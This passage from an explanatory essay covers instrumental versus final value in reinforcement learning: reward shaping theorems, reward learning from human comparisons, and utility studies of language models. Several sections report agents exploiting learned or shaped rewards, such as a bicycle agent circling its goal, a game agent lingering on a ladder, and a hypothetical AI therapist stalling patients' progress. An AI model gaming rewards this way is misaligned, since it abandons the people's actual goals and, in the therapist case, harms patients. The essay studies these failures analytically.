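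Arghal and colleagues also used mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. We might expect about half if it had no preference, but it may have favoured that route for some reason other than the key. When the researchers ran the same mazes without the key, the model often took a different path, but they don't report how often it passed the square where the key had been. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

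Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. That would be something like a stored value, acquired from text instead of from opening doors. But the wording of the prompt may also explain the behavior. The researchers used the same prompt whether or not there was a door, telling the model that it must pick up the key before it could open one. The model was running at its lowest reasoning setting, so it may often have fetched the key just in case, without working out whether it was needed.

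If the model was following a rule of thumb, it should detour for the key less often when it reasons for longer or when the prompt says that the maze has no door. A model that still detoured for the key under both conditions would be behaving more like the miser.

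## Can choices reveal which things are means?

The owner of a chest may know whether she wants her key for the jewels or for its own sake. An observer who sees only her choices, such as an AI system that learns what people want by watching them, has to infer it. In reinforcement learning terms, the observer has to split the value of holding the key into the reward for holding it, which corresponds to final value, and the value of what it leads to. This could fail because her preferences don't split that way, or because several splits fit her choices equally well.

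### When preferences split into rewards

Expected utility theory can assign a utility to each whole history of what happens to an agent. We can always define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But this amount may depend on everything that came before, so picking up a key could have a different reward on Tuesday than on Monday. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which each kind of step can have a single reward, whatever came before it.

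They add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It requires that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. For example, if γ is 1 for eating soup, a diner who prefers fish to chicken must prefer soup then fish to soup then chicken by the same amount. We can test this by checking whether she is indifferent between two coin tosses, one for "soup then fish" or "chicken alone" and the other for "soup then chicken" or "fish alone".

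Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if we can write the utility of a history as

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* is the first step, *h* is everything after it, and *r(t)* is the reward for the step. This has the same form as a value function, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

Preferences break the fifth axiom if an earlier step reverses a preference between later ones. A diner who prefers red wine to white, except after fish, has no single reward for a glass of red. We can avoid this by treating "red wine after fish" as a separate kind of step, much as we added the door to the outcome for the agent in the corridor.

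*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar limit for policies. Suppose a caretaker passes two doors each night and should lock exactly one, no matter which. His reward depends only on which door he is at and what he does there. If locking only the first door and locking only the second are both best, then locking and not locking must be equally good at each door. He would therefore do just as well by locking both or neither. A reward can represent the task only if the description of his situation at the second door includes whether he locked the first.

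*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A reward can make a set of policies exactly the best ones only if the set contains every policy that keeps to a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state, and no others. So no reward can express the task "always go in the same direction", or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

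*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a different objection, that the five axioms exclude goals an agent can't compare. If the traveller can't compare seeing her brother with learning the violin, she has no reward function in this sense, though she may still know which of her vouchers are means.

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the rewards are unique apart from their unit. An empty history has a utility of 0, so *r(t)* is the utility of a history in which step *t* happens and nothing follows. We could ask the owner whether she would rather pick up the key and have nothing else ever happen, or have nothing happen at all. If she wants the key only for the jewels, she should be indifferent. But nobody can offer her that choice. She can only choose between courses of action, and many different rewards can fit those choices.

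### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find it, so researchers often add rewards for progress. They call this *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that are always safe. Let Φ be a function, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. We can add

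$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from a state *s* to a state *s′* without changing which policies are best.

To see why, we can add up these extra rewards for an agent that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. That term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

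Suppose holding a key has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for picking up the key and −5 for putting it down. Each step of holding it gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which makes up for the discounting. If the agent picks up the key, holds it for one step and puts it down, the discounted extra rewards add up to 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.

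Now suppose we instead pay the agent 2 for every step of holding the key. Opening the chest brings a reward of 10 and uses up the key. For an agent that already has the key, the totals are:

| Extra reward | Open the chest now | Hold the key for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| From the potential | 5 | −5 |
| 2 for each step of holding the key | 10 | 20 |

The potential lowers both totals by 5, so the agent still opens the chest. If the agent instead receives a reward at every step, it gets a higher total by never using the key.

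The same mistake explains some well-known failures of reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to its destination. It rode round the destination indefinitely and never arrived. Under a potential, the agent would have lost reward when it moved away. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps round a loop can still earn a positive extra reward under a potential, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

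*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the state in which a task ends needs a potential of 0. Otherwise, the agent could receive 4.5 for picking up the key and then finish the task without later losing that amount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from a change of unit, additions of this form are the only ones that preserve the best policies in every environment. Other additions may be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a reward of 0.5 for every step of holding the key would total 5 if the agent held it forever, so the agent would still open the chest for 10.

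The theorem implies that an observer can't identify an agent's rewards from its best behaviour alone. For example, the agent that walks to the kitchen passes through three rooms with values of 8.1, 9 and 10. If we use these values as potentials, every step towards the kitchen has a reward of 0, including the last one, where the potential of the nearest room cancels the 10 for the food. Standing still has a reward between −1 and −0.81, and walking back has a lower one. We could therefore describe the agent as wanting food, or as indifferent to food but averse to standing still and going back, because walking to the kitchen is best in both cases.

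Watching the agent learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that gets extra rewards from a potential function with one that gets none but starts with correspondingly higher stored values. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably. So even with a complete record of an agent's learning, we may not be able to tell whether it gets a small reward for picking up keys or just started with a higher stored value for doing so.

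This ambiguity does little harm if we only want to predict or copy the agent's best behaviour. It does harm when an observer mistakes the value of a state for a reward the agent gets every moment it spends there.

### Staying at the means for ever

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small degree of this mistake can ruin an agent's behaviour. Its example has three states: the common state, with reward 0; the instrumental goal, with reward −1; and the terminal goal, with a large reward *M*. An agent that tries to leave the common state has only a small chance ε of reaching the instrumental goal at each step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state.

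The aim is to get as much reward per step as possible, on average. The best policy is always to move on, which gives an average of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.97. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which gives −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its unit and zero point, it is a mixture of the true reward and the value function:

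$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^{*}$$

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Value here is relative, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The means is then worth about 97, nearly as much as the end, because the end is only one step away. With β at 0.05, the learned rewards are:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
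| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The learned reward for the end is still about 25 times that for the means. But the agent can collect a learned reward of 3.9 at every step by staying at the means, whereas after each visit to the end it has to wait about 100 steps for its next chance to move on. Always moving on would give an average learned reward of about 1.02 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means for ever, earning a true reward of −1 per step. In this example, a mixture with slightly more than 2 per cent value is enough to make the agent stay.

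Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent will get the worst possible average if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The mixture rewards the agent again for every step it remains at the means. Using a useful state's value as a potential would instead guide the agent towards the end, because the agent would lose reward for leaving the end or putting off the next step.

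### How a learner confuses the two

The mixture can come from an ordinary way of learning rewards from people's choices, which Paul Christiano and co-authors popularised in 2017. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The learning program treats each choice as a comparison of the clips' total rewards, and searches for the rewards that best explain the choices.

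But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Suppose one clip ends with the agent holding a key and the other, from the same starting point, ends with it empty-handed. A viewer who cares only about the jewels will usually pick the clip with the key. If *V* is her value for each final state, a standard model of slightly random choice gives the probability of this as

$$\sigma\bigl(V(\text{key}) - V(\text{no key})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

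The program models the probability that she chooses the key as σ(r̂(key) − r̂(no key)). It matches her choices only if the difference in learned reward equals the difference in value. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited one-step comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. In the example with three states, an agent trained with the value function as its reward will stay at the means if *M* is slightly above 1 and ε is small.

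According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if it has two features:

- there are states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often;
- there are states with a high value that the agent can visit often, but whose reward is well below average.

Their proofs that conflation leads to the worst possible behaviour cover only the three-state example, and they accept that a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they point to a similar failure in an experiment that Borja Ibarz and co-authors reported in 2018. An agent trained on a learned reward was playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which it had to climb along a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It stayed on the top rung instead. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could do that only once, but it could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

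Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists first ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from transcripts of their sessions might credit the AI therapist every time a patient resisted for a minute. Since a cured patient doesn't come back, the AI could earn more reward by never moving on to longer periods.

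### Learning what people expect as well as what they want

An obvious remedy is to include the viewer's expectations in the model of her choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that she scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value she assigns to its final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learning program fits the reward *r* and the value *V* together. It can separate them because a state's reward counts every time the agent passes through it, while value counts only once, at the end of the clip.

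For example, the owner of the chest might compare two clips that both begin and end with an agent standing empty-handed at a door. In one, the agent picks up the key, carries it for ten steps and puts it down. In the other, the agent waits. Her value for the final state is the same in both clips, so it cancels out. If she prefers the clip with the key, holding the key must have some reward for her, unless she cares about something else that differs between the clips.

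This comparison can't detect a reward for picking up the key if an equal penalty for putting it down cancels it, but such a reward would be harmless. To find it anyway, we can compare clips that begin in different states. For instance, the agent might start with the key and put it down in one clip, and never have the key in the other.

The program doesn't need the viewer's beliefs to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often preferred different clips. With enough comparisons, the program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned faster when both clips ended on the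 same square.

These simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, but real viewers may not. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the viewer thinks each clip has only a temporary effect on what happens later. That fits a robot moving around a grid better than someone who might lose her only key for good. Still, the method has an advantage over the usual one even if the viewer ignores the future, because the program can then set every *V* to 0.

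Another approach is to model what the person thinks will cause what. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that utility functions hide the reasons for people's values. If Miriam gets a flu jab, a utility function can show that she prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers it because she wants to avoid flu. He proposes writing the value of an outcome *o* as

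$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r(o)* is the final value of *o*. Each impact is the difference that *o* makes to how much value the agent expects from another outcome *xᵢ*. This extends the with-and-without rule from objects to outcomes.

Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she thinks the jab lowers her chance of catching it from 0.3 to 0.1. The jab's impact is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. If being vaccinated is worth 2 to her in total, it has no final value. But if she believes she is immune to flu, the impact is 0 and she must have some other reason for wanting the jab. An observer who knows only the total of 2 can't tell these cases apart.

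De Font-Reaulx is mainly interested in predicting values that people have never had a chance to show. He has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he wouldn't want one there. His proposal is only a sketch, and it raises the question of what to do when someone's beliefs are false. If a person smokes because he thinks it is harmless, an assistant that separates his ends from his beliefs still has to decide whether to hand him a cigarette.

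*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) turns the idea into a general constraint. Vassend defines the value of *x* given *y* as *u(x, y)* − *u(y)*, the amount *x* adds once *y* is settled. He argues that once a thing's direct effects are settled, its added value should not depend on anything else except its causes. If that added value is always 0, the thing matters only for what it leads to.

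Suppose an open chest is worth 10 to its owner, and an open chest together with the key is worth 12. The key adds 2 even though the chest is open in both cases, so it seems to have final value. But this conclusion holds only if we have included every relevant effect. If the key also makes her feel safe, the 2 may be the value of that feeling.

Vassend suggests using his condition to narrow down the rewards that could explain someone's behaviour. He doesn't test this, and his theory assumes that we already know the causal relations. To predict a person's choices, we need to know which causal relations they believe in.

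Observers can also change the environment and see what the agent does. In 2017 Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh showed that watching someone perform several different tasks makes her rewards less ambiguous. But rearranging the three rooms won't reveal a reward that comes from a potential, since the shaping theorem holds for every layout. Taking the food away will work better, because an agent that wants food then has no reason to walk to the kitchen, while one that just dislikes standing still and going back will walk there as before.

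Learned rewards may also fail in a new environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Someone who fits a reward to an agent's behaviour in one environment therefore has to check it in others before treating it as what the agent wants.

### Do language models value means as means?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to detect instrumental value in the stated preferences of large language models. They repeatedly asked models which of two described states of the world they preferred, and fitted a utility to each state. They then wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. For instance, one starting state might lead to the better final state with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.2.

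A model that assigns utilities of 10 and 0 to the good and bad results, and values the starting states only for what they lead to, should assign the starting states utilities of 7 and 2. For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues looked for the final-state rewards whose value function best matched all four utilities. They called the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*. It was substantially lower in larger, more capable models, which they took as evidence that larger models value some states as means.

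As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard, for example, made a promotion less likely. The loss was then much higher, so how well a value function fits the utilities depends on the probabilities.

It is less clear that the models were calculating the value of the starting states. A model could have learned from its training text that hard work and promotions are good, and rated both highly. Its ratings would then fit realistic probabilities but not unrealistic ones. The control can't distinguish these explanations if only the fitted value function used the unrealistic probabilities. If the models were also given those probabilities and still rated hard work highly, they were relying on something like a stored value.

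Outcome devaluation would be a more direct test. The researchers could tell a model that the company has abolished promotions, or that a promotion now brings only longer hours, and see whether the model's rating of hard work falls. They could also check whether the rating changes in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Later work supports some of the other findings in *Utility Engineering*. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure for fitting utilities with seven newer models. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. These choices were about religions, animals, countries and policies, so the result confirms that models rank outcomes consistently, but it does not show that they value means for the sake of ends.

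The same paper found a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had already seen signs of this gap when their largest models, free to give any answer, named the option with the highest fitted utility only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. If a model's stated preference for an end doesn't affect what it does, a matching preference for the means is little evidence of what it would pursue.

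*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices were coherent about economic content but also varied with features that should not matter economically. This variation is a problem for any test based on small differences between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers. They also tested two models and found that each model's utilities stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings.

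*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating a model's utilities for outcomes separately from how it plans. In games with a partner, the value of an action can depend on what the model predicts the partner will do, even if its preferences over outcomes stay the same. Someone who inferred its preferences directly from its actions would mistake a change in those predictions for a change in preferences.

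It would also help to test these methods on models whose ends we already know. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open model to have a specific attitude to risk, then recovered that attitude from the model's choices. Similarly, one could train one model to value promotions only for the salary and another to value them for their own sake, then check whether the instrumentality loss distinguishes them.
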